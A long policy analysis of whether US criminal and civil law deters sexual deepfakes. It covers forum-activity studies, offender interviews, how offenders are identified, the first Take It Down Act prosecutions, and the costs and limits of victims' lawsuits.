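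Forum traffic rises and falls for many reasons, so the researchers compared each deepfake section with a "synthetic control", a mixture of other pornographic genres on the same forum, weighted to closely follow the deepfake section before the vote. Any gap between the two after the vote is the estimated effect. To see whether chance could produce such a gap, the researchers repeated the exercise on the other genres, which the law should not have affected.

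| Forum and section | Posts per week, compared with the control | New contributors per week, compared with the control | Did it diverge more than every comparison genre? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, sexual requests | +3,294 | Users are anonymous | Yes |
| Forum A, fakes and deepfakes | +737 | +111 | Yes |
| Forum B, AI-generated | +103 | +11 | Yes |
| Forum B, fakes | +17 | No reliable estimate | No |
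| Forum B, celebrities | −65 | No reliable estimate | No |

The estimated increases are large for the first two forums. The 4chan section averaged roughly 10,000 posts a week over the period, so its increase was about a third of normal traffic. The section on Forum A averaged roughly 1,500, so its increase was about half. The 4chan estimate is the least certain of the increases because only nine other 4chan sections were suitable for comparison. The only decline was among celebrity images on Forum B, and chance could easily explain it.

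Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the shock moved activity around without suppressing it. They point to 2018, when Congress passed two laws against online sex trafficking, FOSTA and SESTA, and two large sex-advertising sites stopped operating. Another team found no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women, and within months advertising had grown on offshore sites. MrDeepFakes itself had absorbed many members of Reddit's banned forum.

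But migration cannot explain the whole increase. An earlier study counted about 49,000 posts on MrDeepFakes, or around 130 a week over its seven years, far fewer than the extra posts on Forum A alone. Either the people who moved became much more active or something else raised the numbers. The obvious candidate is AI itself, which became better and easier to use throughout the period. The synthetic controls cannot correct for that, because the researchers built them from genres that have little to do with AI. The "AI-generated" section on Forum B presumably also includes pictures of people who do not exist.

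Other events make the vote's effect hard to isolate. Posting on Forum A began to diverge from its control in mid-March, six weeks before the vote and around a compliance deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. When the researchers moved the starting date back to that deadline, the average gap hardly changed, at 763 posts a week. They acknowledge that they cannot tell which law people were reacting to. 4chan was also offline from 14 to 25 April, returning three days before the House voted.

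The study is therefore weak evidence that the law increased the abuse, but much better evidence that there was no large, visible fall. It measured the effect of passing the law, not of enforcing it. The data end before any court had convicted anyone under the Act and more than seven months before platforms had to remove images within 48 hours, and the researchers saw no sign of takedowns on the three forums. If the risk of being caught is what deters people, a law under which nobody has yet gone to prison should not be expected to deter much, so advocates of prosecution can reasonably say that the study came too early.

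The study doesn't show whether civil suits deter. The 2022 federal right to sue was in force throughout the study, so the researchers couldn't compare behavior before and after it took effect.

### People who know the law

Medeiros and colleagues examined about 282,000 comments on 4chan and 78,000 submissions to Reddit from June to November 2025, which give some evidence of why people kept posting. They found that many members of these communities knew about the legislation and were unconcerned by it. In October one 4chan user asked whether the new American law had led to any arrests. Another replied that it had not, and that people were still posting celebrity deepfakes every day. The second user was estimating the chance of a sanction from the cases they had heard about, much as Tyler's account would predict.

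Some users felt reassured because they misunderstood the law. In August a user told the others that sexual fakes of celebrities were still legal in the United Kingdom. But the Online Safety Act 2023 had made it a crime in England and Wales to share altered intimate images without consent (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, 2024).

The American Take It Down Act did affect some people's behaviour. Several long-standing members wrote that they kept more extreme images for private groups, which they believed the Act did not reach. They may be wrong, since the Act does not define "publish". Moving images to private groups helps the victim a little if fewer people see them, but she and the police are also less likely to find out.

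Forum comments are a biased source because users who read about the Act and stopped posting leave no comment explaining why. The researchers also do not estimate what proportion of users were unconcerned. Their evidence shows that the law failed to deter some committed participants, as one would expect of a new law with few cases behind it.

The federal Act has no offence aimed at teaching people to make fakes or at advertising nudify services, so even its longest sentences give someone who only does those things little to fear. Medeiros and colleagues identified 71 named 4chan users who began posting fakes after first taking part in other ways, and 40 of them had already interacted with members who teach newcomers. This does not prove that the teaching made the difference, because the researchers do not say how many newcomers had the same contact and never made a fake. They still recommend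 extending liability to these supporting roles.

Companies' own rules seem to have had some effect. In May 2025 a large public host of AI image models removed models designed to reproduce real people. Two months later, mentions of tools and other resources on 4chan rose briefly, which the researchers read as a possible sign that users had moved there from the host. Some users complained that they could no longer find models of particular women. But the data begin in June, after the ban, so the peak can't be compared with the level before it. On Reddit, promotion of the most-mentioned nudify service collapsed after the service changed its terms in October 2025 and users began losing credits they had earned. Some promoters switched to competitors. Promoters apparently responded quickly to losing a small but certain reward.

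### What offenders say

Forum regulars are a small and unusual group. Umbach and colleagues surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries in May and June 2023, and 1.8% said they had created, shared or threatened to share a deepfake pornographic video. The rate ranged from 0.3% in Belgium to 2.6% in the United States. The true rates are probably higher, since respondents had to admit this to a survey company. The question also left out still images, which most nudify services produce.

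Even so, if 1% of the roughly 265 million adults in the United States had done one of these things, about 2,650 of them would have to face a sanction to match the hypothetical one-in-a-thousand chance. Umbach and colleagues observe that very few people have been prosecuted anywhere.

They also point out that people in countries with specific laws still reported offending, and conclude that the laws are inadequate to deter it. A single survey can't support that conclusion, because nobody knows how many people in those countries would have offended without the laws. Belgium had the lowest rate and no specific law, while Australia had one of the highest rates and laws in several of its states. Such differences may arise because countries legislate when they already have a problem, or because respondents in some countries are more candid than in others. The survey also predates South Korea's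 2024 crackdown on sexual deepfakes.

Their other argument is more persuasive. A law can deter only people who know about it, and only 28% of respondents knew even a little about deepfake pornography. The researchers infer that still fewer knew the relevant law, though they did not ask about it. Interviews by eSafety, the Australian regulator, also support this argument. Its summary, *Image-based abuse perp motivations*, covers 16 adults who had committed image-based abuse, mostly with real images. Few knew that their behaviour was illegal, except for those who had photographed strangers or handled sexual images of children. Some said they knew of "numerous people" who had got away with similar things.

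People who do not know the law need a different response from the 4chan users who have read the statute and dismissed it. A heavier penalty cannot deter people who have never heard of it, but publicity might deter some of them cheaply.

The fullest interviews specifically about deepfakes are in *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, by Flynn, Powell and colleagues (2025). In June 2024 they spoke to ten people in Australia who had made and shared sexualized deepfakes and fifteen who had been victims. None of the ten had faced any legal sanction. One said his former partner had threatened to go to the police but had not. Three victims had tried to report the abuse, but the police took no action. Officers advised one to change her phone number and told another to delete the photo.

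The ten gave reasons that fit the economic model to very different degrees:

- Some were angry. One man circulated fakes of a woman he worked with, after their relationship ended, in workplace chat groups and a group that included her adult daughter. He knew it might harm her and described himself as "out of control". A threat of prison or damages may do little at such a moment.
- Some were joking, or said they were. Men made fakes of male friends for stag parties and enjoyed the laughter and praise. They accepted that sexual deepfakes could be harmful, but not that theirs were, so they had little reason to think a law against them applied.
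- Several were curious about what the technology could do and surprised at how easy it was. People like this may be the easiest to put off, because they have little invested in going ahead.
- At least one thought about detection. A man who put fake nudes of his former partner on dating apps avoided using photographs that other people could trace to him. The risk made him more careful without making him stop.

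Flynn and colleagues argue that the lack of consequences led offenders to see their behaviour as less harmful. They support criminal laws but also want controls on the tools and their advertising. Their sample is small, and a recruitment company found the participants among people who had agreed to take part in research. Like the forum studies, the study also has a built-in bias, because anyone the law had deterred would not have qualified for an interview as an offender.

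Other studies support the general picture. Mink, Qin and Redmiles (2026), in *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation*, interviewed 28 people who make sexual content with AI, recruiting them from communities that forbid non-consensual images. Three said they had made such images anyway. Their motives included sexual gratification, boredom, status and payment, and some insisted they had done no harm. Powell, Scott and colleagues (2022), in *Perpetration of Image-Based Sexual Abuse*, surveyed 6,109 people in Britain, Australia and New Zealand and found that 17.5% had taken, shared or threatened to share intimate images without consent. People who played down the harm and excused offenders were more likely to have done it themselves, but offenders may adopt those attitudes afterwards to feel better about themselves.

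If many offenders do not think they are doing anything wrong, a conviction might also deter by changing what people regard as acceptable. A large or well-reported civil award could have some of the same effect. This is close to Delfino's argument about public condemnation. PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* describes a newer survey whose researchers call for measures against the "seeming normalization" of viewing these images, but they did not test whether legal cases would help.

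### The studies that are missing

In *Image-based sexual abuse*, Henry, Flynn and Powell (2019) wrote that it remained unclear whether Australia's various criminal and other responses to this abuse had brought any benefits. None of the later studies answers that question for the American states, because none compares offending before and after a state passed its deepfake law, or between states with and without one.

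There is no equivalent of Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's study for damages, and none of these researchers tests whether a right to sue, a large award or a fixed sum of $150,000 makes anyone less likely to create or share an intimate deepfake. The claim that civil liability deters individuals rests on the economic model, which predicts little effect on people who have no money and do not expect to be identified. The case for prison is better supported only in the sense that criminologists have studied criminal punishment for decades, and nobody has shown that such punishment reduces this particular abuse either.

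A good study would be difficult but possible. States passed their laws at different times, and a few added a right to sue when their neighbours did not, so researchers could survey the same age groups in states with and without a given law over several years. Police reports and court filings would be poor measures, because a new law encourages victims to come forward, which makes the abuse seem to increase. Forum posts would not help much either, since most do not reveal where the author lives. A national law is even harder to evaluate, because it leaves no states without the law for comparison.

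The evidence on companies is indirect but more encouraging. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro report that AI companies and service providers began changing their policies as the Take It Down Act neared enactment, and most of the sites named in Chiu's lawsuit later closed. Neither example isolates the effect of a legal threat. Payment companies were also pressuring the model host, for instance, which lost the ability to take credit cards in the same month that it banned models of real people. Still, a business that needs a bank, a web host and an app store has much more to lose than a fourteen-year-old with a phone, and is far easier to find.

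## Who can find and pursue the wrongdoer

Pupils at a school often know within a day who made a deepfake picture, but proving it is difficult. According to Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI*, the lawyer Matthew Faranda-Diedrich finds that in most of his deepfake cases both the victims and the makers are between 14 and 16.

Tracing is harder when a fake appears on a website under a username. Someone then has to link the account to a person, which investigators call attribution, before the companies involved delete their records.

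### From a username to a name

Suppose a woman finds fake nudes of herself on an American image-sharing site and knows only the username of the account that posted them. The site probably has the email address used to register the account and the IP addresses used to log in. An internet provider assigns an IP address, which is a number, to a connection and can often match it to a customer. Someone then has to work out which member of the household used the account, and the best evidence of that is usually on a phone or laptop.

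Police and prosecutors can demand all of this before they charge anyone. A federal prosecutor can subpoena the site and the provider for a grand jury without asking a judge, and in child-exploitation cases the FBI can issue subpoenas itself. Investigators can move very quickly. On the day it took on an unrelated case in January 2025, a task force searched databases for the likely owner of a Cash App account and subpoenaed Google for account details and IP logs, according to an FBI affidavit on the U.S. Department of Justice website.

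The woman first has to sue an unnamed defendant, "John Doe", and ask the judge for permission to send subpoenas early. Federal rules normally forbid them until the two sides have met to plan the case, which is impossible when nobody knows who the defendant is. Her lawyer then subpoenas the site for the account's records, and then the internet provider for the customer's name. A cable company must warn the customer before giving out his name, so he may have weeks to object or to wipe his phone.

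The First Amendment protects anonymous speech, so judges also want some evidence before they unmask a speaker. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court required plaintiffs to try to notify the poster and to produce evidence for each part of their claim. The Delaware Supreme Court set a similar test in *Doe v. Cahill* (2005). The posts in those cases criticized a company and a town councilman, and might have been lawful. A woman who can swear that she never posed for the picture and never agreed to it should find the test much easier to meet.

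| Step | Police and prosecutors | Private plaintiff |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a company deleting records | A request that American providers must obey, for 90 days at a time | A letter, which the company may be free to ignore |
| Get the account holder's details | Subpoena, before any charge | Subpoena, after suing and getting a judge's permission |
| Read messages stored by the provider | Search warrant | Not available from the provider; she must ask the defendant for them |
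| Examine a phone | Search warrant, without warning | Inspection order, after the defendant knows about the case |
| Get evidence from abroad | Treaty requests and direct contact with foreign police | Formal requests through the courts, often slow |
| Take over a website's address | Seizure warrant, on probable cause | Court order, after suing |

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 lets providers give private litigants account records but not the contents of communications. This matters because the proof of who made an image and why is often in messages.

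Suing unnamed people can work. Strike 3 Holdings, which makes pornographic films, has sued thousands of John Does for downloading them. But file-sharing networks reveal each downloader's IP address, so the company doesn't need a first subpoena to get it, and it can file nearly identical complaints. An ordinary victim goes through the process once, with a lawyer who may never have done it before.

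Even two successful subpoenas may identify the wrong person. In *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales* (2018), a film company traced a download to the internet account of a man who ran an adult care home, where residents and visitors could use the connection. A federal appeals court held that having the account in his name was not enough to make him a plausible defendant. A detective with the same evidence could apply for a warrant to search the devices in the home, though a judge might want more than an IP address.

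Some obstacles hinder private plaintiffs and prosecutors equally. A maker may have used a disposable email address and a virtual private network, a service that hides his IP address and may keep no logs. Neither a subpoena nor a warrant can produce records that a provider never kept or deleted months ago. Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, told Michigan Public that it is "incredibly difficult" to know which service someone used without access to his devices or browser history. A lawyer for some of the Lancaster girls wanted to sue partly because the prosecution had not told them which platforms the boys used.

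Delay hurts private plaintiffs more than prosecutors. Most federal appeals courts have held that suing an unidentified "John Doe" does not stop the time limit from running, so a plaintiff who learns his name after the deadline may be too late to add him.

### Operators behind false names

A company that runs a nudify service leaves more traces than a person who posts one picture, because it needs a web address, a host and a way to take money. Those traces are still hard to follow. Since 2018, registrars have hidden most owners' personal details from the public register of web addresses to comply with European privacy law. A subpoena can uncover them, but the owner may have given the registrar a false name. The payment records may lead to a shell company whose only listed director was paid for the use of their name, and the bank account may be in a third country.

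A private plaintiff can subpoena the American companies along this trail, but she has to ask foreign courts for help with the rest. She must also formally notify the defendant of the lawsuit, which judges sometimes allow by email. If he never appears, she can win by default. But the United States has no treaty in force that obliges other countries to enforce its courts' civil judgments, so she may then need to start new proceedings in the country where he keeps his money. Public lawyers who bring civil cases face most of the same obstacles. Chiu's office was still trying to serve one operator eighteen months after it sued.

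Prosecutors have an advantage over private plaintiffs because foreign police can investigate for them. The Council of Europe's *Domain names publishing nude digital forgeries of famous women seized* (2026) explains that the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, lets its members ask one another to preserve, seize and hand over digital evidence.

The convention helped with the first seizure of web addresses under the Take It Down Act, in June 2026. CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com carried hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes of politicians, first ladies, journalists, athletes and other well-known women, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. Italian police told American investigators about the site. The Americans shared the evidence they gathered with France, where police opened their own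 investigation, arrested a man in Nice on French charges and seized cryptocurrency. Meanwhile, a federal judge in New Jersey issued the seizure warrant after finding probable cause that the addresses were being used to break the Act.

No private plaintiff could have arranged the seizure, and none of the women had to identify herself in a lawsuit. Federal agents also did not need to find the site's operator. An American company, Verisign, runs the central register of .com addresses, so agents can redirect a .com site wherever its owner lives. They have much less control over addresses with foreign endings, and Koltai says services often buy several addresses so they can move when they lose one.

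State prosecutors can also seize websites. In September 2026 the Manhattan District Attorney, Alvin Bragg, seized twelve sites with sexual deepfakes of about 1,200 people (Cole, 2026, *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*). Bragg relied on New York law and said his office could act against any site that people can open in Manhattan. In October federal prosecutors in Virginia seized two more addresses, belonging to a site that sold hacked photographs and videos, including some of children, and there was again an arrest in France. That case involved intimate images but not deepfakes (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026, *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites*).

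### The first federal defendants

By late July 2026, fourteen months after the Take It Down Act became law, federal prosecutors had charged at least three people under it and convicted one, according to Beck in *Fake Images and Real Victims*.

James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, harassed at least six women from December 2024 to June 2025 with threats and nude images, some real and some made with AI. One of the women confided in him about the messages without knowing he was sending them, and he replied that his heart hurt for her. Two days after she went to the local police, officers questioned Strahler, and he admitted it. They arrested him for a municipal offence, and he received an order not to contact her.

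It took two days to find Strahler but months to stop him. In April 2025 the woman's co-workers began receiving the images. When police examined Strahler's phone, they found other victims, and the case went to the FBI, which arrested him that June. Investigators found more than 24 AI platforms on the phone. He had also put the faces of boys from his community into sexual images and posted more than 700 images to a site dedicated to child sexual abuse, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*.

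Strahler pleaded guilty on 7 April 2026 to cyberstalking, producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse and publishing digital forgeries. On 8 September a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison (404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). Publishing digital forgeries, the new offence under the Take It Down Act, carries at most two years when the victim is an adult, so the older offences must account for most of the sentence. The Act was in force for only the last few weeks of the harassment. Prosecutors could probably have won a long prison sentence without it.

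The cases against Cornelius Shannon and Arturo Hernandez are better tests, because prosecutors in Brooklyn charged both men under the Act alone. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* sets out the allegations, which both men are presumed innocent of:

- Shannon, 51, from New Jersey, published at least 360 albums showing about 90 women. People viewed them millions of times.
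- Hernandez, 20, from Texas, published about 113 albums showing about 50 women, some of them private individuals. These drew nearly a million views.

Both sets of figures start on 19 May 2025, the day the Act became law. Police arrested the men a year later, and neither case appears to have reached a plea or verdict by early December 2026.

Neither man was hard to identify. Shannon allegedly used a photograph of himself as his profile picture, and the FBI matched it to driving-licence records. Hernandez used anonymous email addresses, but FindLaw recounts that he used similar usernames on different sites and had an Instagram account with his name and an email address linked to the uploads. Agents also traced an IP address to the town where he had gone to high school. Tech Newsday's *FBI arrests two men in major crackdown on AI deepfake porn* also cites PayPal and Apple records and an Instagram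 photograph that Hernandez had saved and somebody later turned into a fake.

Investigators could have obtained most of those records with subpoenas, which a private plaintiff can also send. The FBI's advantage was that it could combine all the records, for fifty women at once, without anyone having to hire a lawyer. These were also the easy cases to solve, so they provide little evidence of how often the FBI succeeds against someone careful.

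The prosecutors' announcement gives the maximum as two years for each man, although FindLaw suggests that each fake could carry its own sentence. Two years looks short beside the complaint against Hernandez, which lists 57 items involving nine victims.

Counting only charges under the Act understates what federal prosecutors do, because they often use other offences:

| Defendant | Victims | Federal charges | Position by early December 2026 |
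|---|---|---|---|
| James Strahler | At least six women, and several boys | Publishing forgeries; cyberstalking; obscene depictions of child abuse | 15 years in prison |
| Cornelius Shannon | About 90 women | Publishing forgeries | No outcome reported |
| Arturo Hernandez | About 50 women | Publishing forgeries | No outcome reported |
| Anthony Belford | One college student | Cyberstalking | No outcome reported |
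| Jack Erselius | 13 girls under 18 | Receiving child pornography; 11 counts of cyberstalking | 15 years in prison |

Belford, who is also presumed innocent, allegedly posted AI-made nudes of a Georgia student through fake accounts between January and March 2025 (U.S. Department of Justice's *New York Man Faces Federal Cyberstalking Charge After Posting AI-Generated Nude Images* (2026)). Prosecutors could not have used the Act because it did not exist yet. Erselius, a 20-year-old in Iowa, made nude images of girls and sent out details of where they lived (U.S. Department of Justice's *Montezuma Man Sentenced to 15 Years in Federal Prison* (2026)).

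Beck concludes that the Act has been useful against the most prolific and persistent offenders, but doubts that it will reach many isolated cases. The pattern so far supports this. A boy who makes one fake of a classmate is far more likely to face local police than the FBI.

### How many reports lead to a charge

Three defendants in fourteen months is a tiny number compared with any measure of the abuse. TechSpot reports that the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received more than 1.5 million tips related to AI in 2025. But most came from Amazon, which had found known abuse images in data it collected to train AI models, so they rarely pointed to someone who had made a fake. The centre's separate figure of over 30,000 reports of people trying to generate abuse images is a better guide to the police workload.

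There seems to be no national figure for how often American police charge someone over an intimate deepfake. England and Wales have had a specific offence of sharing intimate images since 2015, and the domestic-abuse charity Refuge obtained figures for it from 24 police forces. Those forces recorded 13,860 offences between January 2019 and July 2022, and only 4%, about 550, led to a charge or summons.

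An earlier BBC investigation suggests the charge rate had been falling. Across 19 police forces, recorded cases rose from 852 in 2015–16 to 1,853 in 2018–19, while charges fell from 207 to 158, or from about one case in four to one in twelve. Some of the later cases were probably still open when the BBC counted them, and the two sets of forces differ, so the decline may be less steep than it looks.

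These figures cover only real images, because the offence did not extend to fakes until the law changed in 2024. Many victims of real image abuse already know who had the photograph, yet police still charged few people, so identifying the wrongdoer cannot be the whole problem. Victims often withdrew, and until the law changed they had no automatic right to anonymity. Prosecutors also originally had only six months to begin a case for the basic offence of sharing an image, and police can take longer than that to examine a phone.

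South Korean police have made these cases a priority. The National Police Agency recorded 156 sexual deepfake cases in 2021, 160 in 2022 and 180 in 2023. It cleared about half of them each year, meaning that police identified a suspect and finished investigating, whether or not a court convicted anyone. In August 2024 the public learned of Telegram chat groups in which users shared fakes of pupils from hundreds of schools. The police then announced a seven-month crackdown, and the legislature made it a crime even to possess or watch sexual deepfakes.

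| Period | What the police counted | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| January to July 2024 | Deepfake cases reported | 297 |
| All of 2024 | Deepfake cases reported | 1,202 |
| All of 2024 | Suspects identified in those cases | 682, of whom 548 were teenagers |
| 28 August 2024 to 31 March 2025 | Suspects identified in the crackdown | 963, of whom police detained 59 |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | Deepfake cases recorded | 1,553 |

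The rows overlap, so adding them together would double-count. Reports rose from about 42 a month before August 2024 to about 180 a month afterwards. Much of that increase must come from victims responding to police requests to come forward, although the abuse may have grown as well.

The clearance rate seems to have improved despite the extra work. From November 2024 to October 2025, police cleared 77% of all online sexual offences. Deepfakes made up about a third of these offences, so the figure is not directly comparable with the earlier rate for deepfakes alone. The rate probably improved partly because Telegram, which had long ignored Korean requests for user data, began answering them in October 2024, according to the police. Detectives could then go from a username to a phone number in one step.

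South Korea has a national police force for about 51 million people, so one decision in Seoul changed police priorities nationwide. The United States has roughly 18,000 separate police agencies. Similar results in the United States would also raise an awkward question for prosecutors about how to treat minors, because four in five of the Korean suspects in 2024 were teenagers and more than a hundred were under fourteen, too young to punish under Korean criminal law.

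### How many victims sue

Nobody appears to have published a count of the lawsuits that use the 2022 federal right to sue or the state deepfake statutes. Federal court statistics have no category for civil cases about intimate images. Many plaintiffs use pseudonyms, and some victims settle before filing. Few suits reach the news, but that is weak evidence that few are filed, since reporters would rarely cover a case between two former partners.

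There are some signs that deepfake cases are becoming more common. Faranda-Diedrich said that two years earlier he had never heard of one, and that he now has five or six at any one time, though this is one lawyer's workload and includes helping the police. Ars Technica's *Women sue the men who used their Instagram feeds* (2026) describes a suit against men who allegedly used women's photographs to create pornographic AI influencers. One plaintiff was a personal assistant in Arizona who waited tables at weekends, so victims without fame or much money can sue, at least when they can identify the men. People who try to make money from fakes are easier to find because they have to advertise and collect payments.

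Uncertainty about whether the 2022 law covers fakes probably discourages other lawyers. Victims have one good argument that it does, as the National Association of Attorneys General notes. The Take It Down Act defines a digital forgery as a type of "intimate visual depiction" and takes its definition of that phrase from the 2022 law, so a judge could conclude that Congress thinks the phrase includes fakes. But a lawyer working for a share of the award has little reason to spend months unmasking a stranger to test that argument.

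Platforms can find and pursue wrongdoers most easily. Beck reports that X sued a Grok user in July 2026, after he was arrested in a case involving the exploitation of minors. X already held the records of what the account had asked Grok to do, so it did not need a John Doe complaint to get them, whereas a victim would have to go to court to see them.

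## What victims obtain, and at what cost

In the New Jersey school case, the girl's family did not need a subpoena to find out who had made the pictures. According to the complaint she later filed as Jane Doe, a boy at Westfield High School copied photographs of her and other girls from social media, used an app to make them appear nude and shared the results on Snapchat. The school told her parents about the pictures on 20 October 2023. She alleges that the boy's father phoned her mother the same day to discuss what his son had done, as TAPinto's *Lawsuit Criticizes Lack of Charges in Westfield Fake Nude Pix Case* (2024) reports.

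### Why nobody was charged

On 24 January 2024 the police told the family they could not bring charges at that time. School administrators had questioned pupils without a parent or lawyer present, and the mayor and the police chief, Christopher Battiloro, said a court would not admit those interviews. The boy and several potential witnesses would not talk to officers or hand over their devices. Battiloro said police often need statements from victims and witnesses to establish probable cause, the evidence standard for a criminal complaint.

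This does not fully explain the outcome. A judge can issue a search warrant without anyone's cooperation, and can rely on second-hand information that a jury would not hear. Doe and her parents were cooperating, and the school had already identified her as a victim. A search of one phone might have shown who had received the pictures, but it is unclear whether the police asked for a warrant.

They may also have doubted that the boy had committed a crime. New Jersey did not make creating or sharing sexual deepfakes a crime until 2025, when legislators set a penalty of prison and a fine of up to $30,000, according to the local radio station New Jersey 101.5. Doe's lawyer, Shane Vogt, told Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, that state law enforcement officials and others had at first said existing laws did not cover these images. His own research persuaded him that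 the laws did cover them.

### Suing the boy

Doe sued the boy, identified in court papers as K.G., and his parents on 2 February 2024, nine days after the police gave their answer. She sought her actual losses or $150,000 for each time the pictures were shared, plus legal fees (Moen, 2024, *Student Files Federal Suit After AI Image Manipulation*).

Both the 2022 federal right to sue and an older statute for victims of child pornography offences allow that sum. A minor who sues under the older statute could avoid some of the doubt about whether the 2022 law applies to fakes, because federal child pornography law expressly covers pictures altered to show an identifiable child in sexual conduct.

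Within about two weeks, a federal judge temporarily ordered K.G. not to view or share any nude images of the victim, reveal her identity or delete anything from his phone or computer. The police had obtained nothing comparable in three months. But the order did not bind every pupil who already had a copy.

After that the case became much harder. Vogt told Indicator in October 2025 that Doe had initially only wanted to learn what had happened and which images the boy had used. But because she was suing partly under child pornography statutes, people invoked their Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate themselves, and it became "extremely difficult" to get information from anyone.

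A defendant's silence can count against him in a civil case, but it doesn't help the plaintiff find out who still has the pictures. The lack of a prosecution probably made this problem worse, because K.G. could still fear being charged. He would have had much less reason to refuse to answer if a juvenile court had already dealt with him or prosecutors had promised him immunity.

Vogt said confidentiality rules limited what he could disclose about the case. No verdict or settlement appears to have become public since.

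### Suing ClothOff

In October 2025 Doe, then 17, sued over ClothOff, the service she believes K.G. used. The defendants are a company registered in the British Virgin Islands that she says operates the service, and two siblings in Belarus whom she accuses of running it. Vogt is working on the case with a clinic at Yale Law School, whose lawyers and students represent clients free of charge. They want a court to shut the service down and make its owners delete all the images, according to TechCrunch's *A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is to fight deepfake*.

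ClothOff says, as quoted by Indicator, that nobody can use it to create child abuse images and that it blocks pictures of people who have not consented. But one of its advertisements, reproduced in the court papers, offered to "undress anyone".

Before a court can rule, the defendants must receive formal notice of the suit. Belarus and the British Virgin Islands participate in the Hague Service Convention, under which a government office in the defendant's country delivers the papers. That can take months and requires a correct address. TechCrunch reported in early 2026 that finding the defendants had been difficult, and it is still unclear whether the papers have reached them.

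If the defendants never respond, Doe could win by default and, like Chiu's office, take the court's order to American companies that help keep the site online. But she would lose the chance to question the defendants. She alleges that several other nudify services run on ClothOff's software, and a default judgment would not give her the company records that could prove it.

### What a plaintiff needs

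Doe had unusually good legal help. Vogt had represented the wrestler Hulk Hogan in the privacy case that bankrupted the website Gawker, and the Yale clinic later offered to work with him on Doe's case. Most victims would have to find a lawyer who is willing to take the financial risk.

Filing a federal lawsuit cost $405 when Doe sued K.G., but lawyers' time costs far more. In 2013, the National Center for State Courts estimated that the median cost to each side of a case that went through trial was between about $43,000, for a car accident, and $122,000, for professional malpractice. Prices have risen by roughly 40% since then. A case that ends in default is much cheaper, because there is no trial and little exchange of evidence.

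Many American lawyers accept injury cases for a share of the award, often a third, which would be $50,000 of a $150,000 award. But if the lawyer expects only a one-in-five chance of collecting, the case is worth $10,000 to them on average, and a contested case could easily take up more than that in working time. Statutes that make a losing defendant pay legal fees do not solve this, because a defendant who cannot pay the award cannot pay the fees either.

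Plaintiffs therefore look for a defendant with assets. Parents are an obvious choice when a child made the deepfake, but American law seldom makes them fully responsible for a child's deliberate wrongs. Plaintiffs usually have to show that the parents themselves were careless, and home insurance policies commonly exclude deliberate harm.

A school may be a better defendant than a fourteen-year-old because it is more likely to have insurance and property. In June 2026 more than a dozen parents and their daughters sued the Lancaster private school and several unnamed AI companies, according to Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students*. They allege that the school did nothing while boys made hundreds of explicit images. The families will have to prove what the school's staff knew and failed to do, which is harder than proving that the boys made the pictures. The AI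 companies are presumably unnamed because the families still do not know which companies' tools the boys used.

Plaintiffs also need protection from publicity, but defendants may object even when a judge allows pseudonyms. xAI asked a California judge to make several people suing it over Grok reveal their names. In July 2026 the judge refused, finding that their fears of harm and retaliation were reasonable (Kim, 2026, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). xAI then tried to overturn that decision and lost. A pseudonym hides a plaintiff from journalists and future employers, but not from classmates who have already seen the pictures.

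A plaintiff with good lawyers can sometimes do much of the investigating that police would otherwise do. A Pennsylvania woman, J.G., sued a man who had allegedly borrowed her phone and sent himself her private nude photographs. According to her suit, her lawyers worked with 4chan and Meta to get IP addresses that led to him, and linked the same addresses to posts of nude photographs of at least seven other women (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024)). Those photographs were real, but the same method could work for deepfakes.

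A defendant who contests a suit can make it last for years. In Florida, a woman known as Jane Doe sued the online streamer Steven Bonnell in 2025 over an intimate recording that she says he shared without her consent. By June 2026 the two sides were arguing over whether the case needed a trial and whether the court should penalise Bonnell under a federal rule on lost electronic evidence, according to OpenClassActions' *Doe v. Steven Bonnell Lawsuit Update* (2026). The court had moved the trial to August.

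### Large awards and small payments

American courts do not publish separate figures for awards over intimate images, so the best-known awards are those that made the news, which are often the largest. Most of these cases involve real images and general claims such as invasion of privacy, because deepfake statutes are new.

In August 2023 a Texas jury awarded a woman known as D.L. $200 million in compensation and $1 billion in punitive damages against her former boyfriend, who had spread intimate pictures of her. He did not appear in court. Her lawyer acknowledged that she was unlikely to recover the money, but thought the verdict had restored her good name.

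In 2018 a federal judge in California awarded $6.4 million to another woman whose former partner did not defend her suit. That sum included $450,000 for copyright infringement, because she had taken some of the photographs herself. A deepfake victim may be able to bring the same claim if the app altered a photograph she took.

Awards in contested cases can be much smaller. In 2014 a Texas jury awarded $500,000 to a woman whose former boyfriend had posted a sexual video of her. He appealed, and in 2016 a higher court reduced the sum to $345,000. Three cases are too few to establish a typical award, but it isn't surprising that the largest were against defendants who did not appear in court, since nobody disputed the evidence or argued that the sum was too high. Such awards are a poor guide to what a plaintiff would win in a contested case, and an even poorer guide to what she will collect.

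The 2022 law's fixed sum of $150,000 is modest by comparison, but it is still difficult to collect from an ordinary person. Federal law generally lets a creditor take no more than a quarter of someone's take-home pay. A man who takes home $500 a week would lose at most $125 a week, so he would need about 23 years to pay off the award, even without interest. Some states, including Texas and Pennsylvania, largely prohibit taking wages for debts like this.

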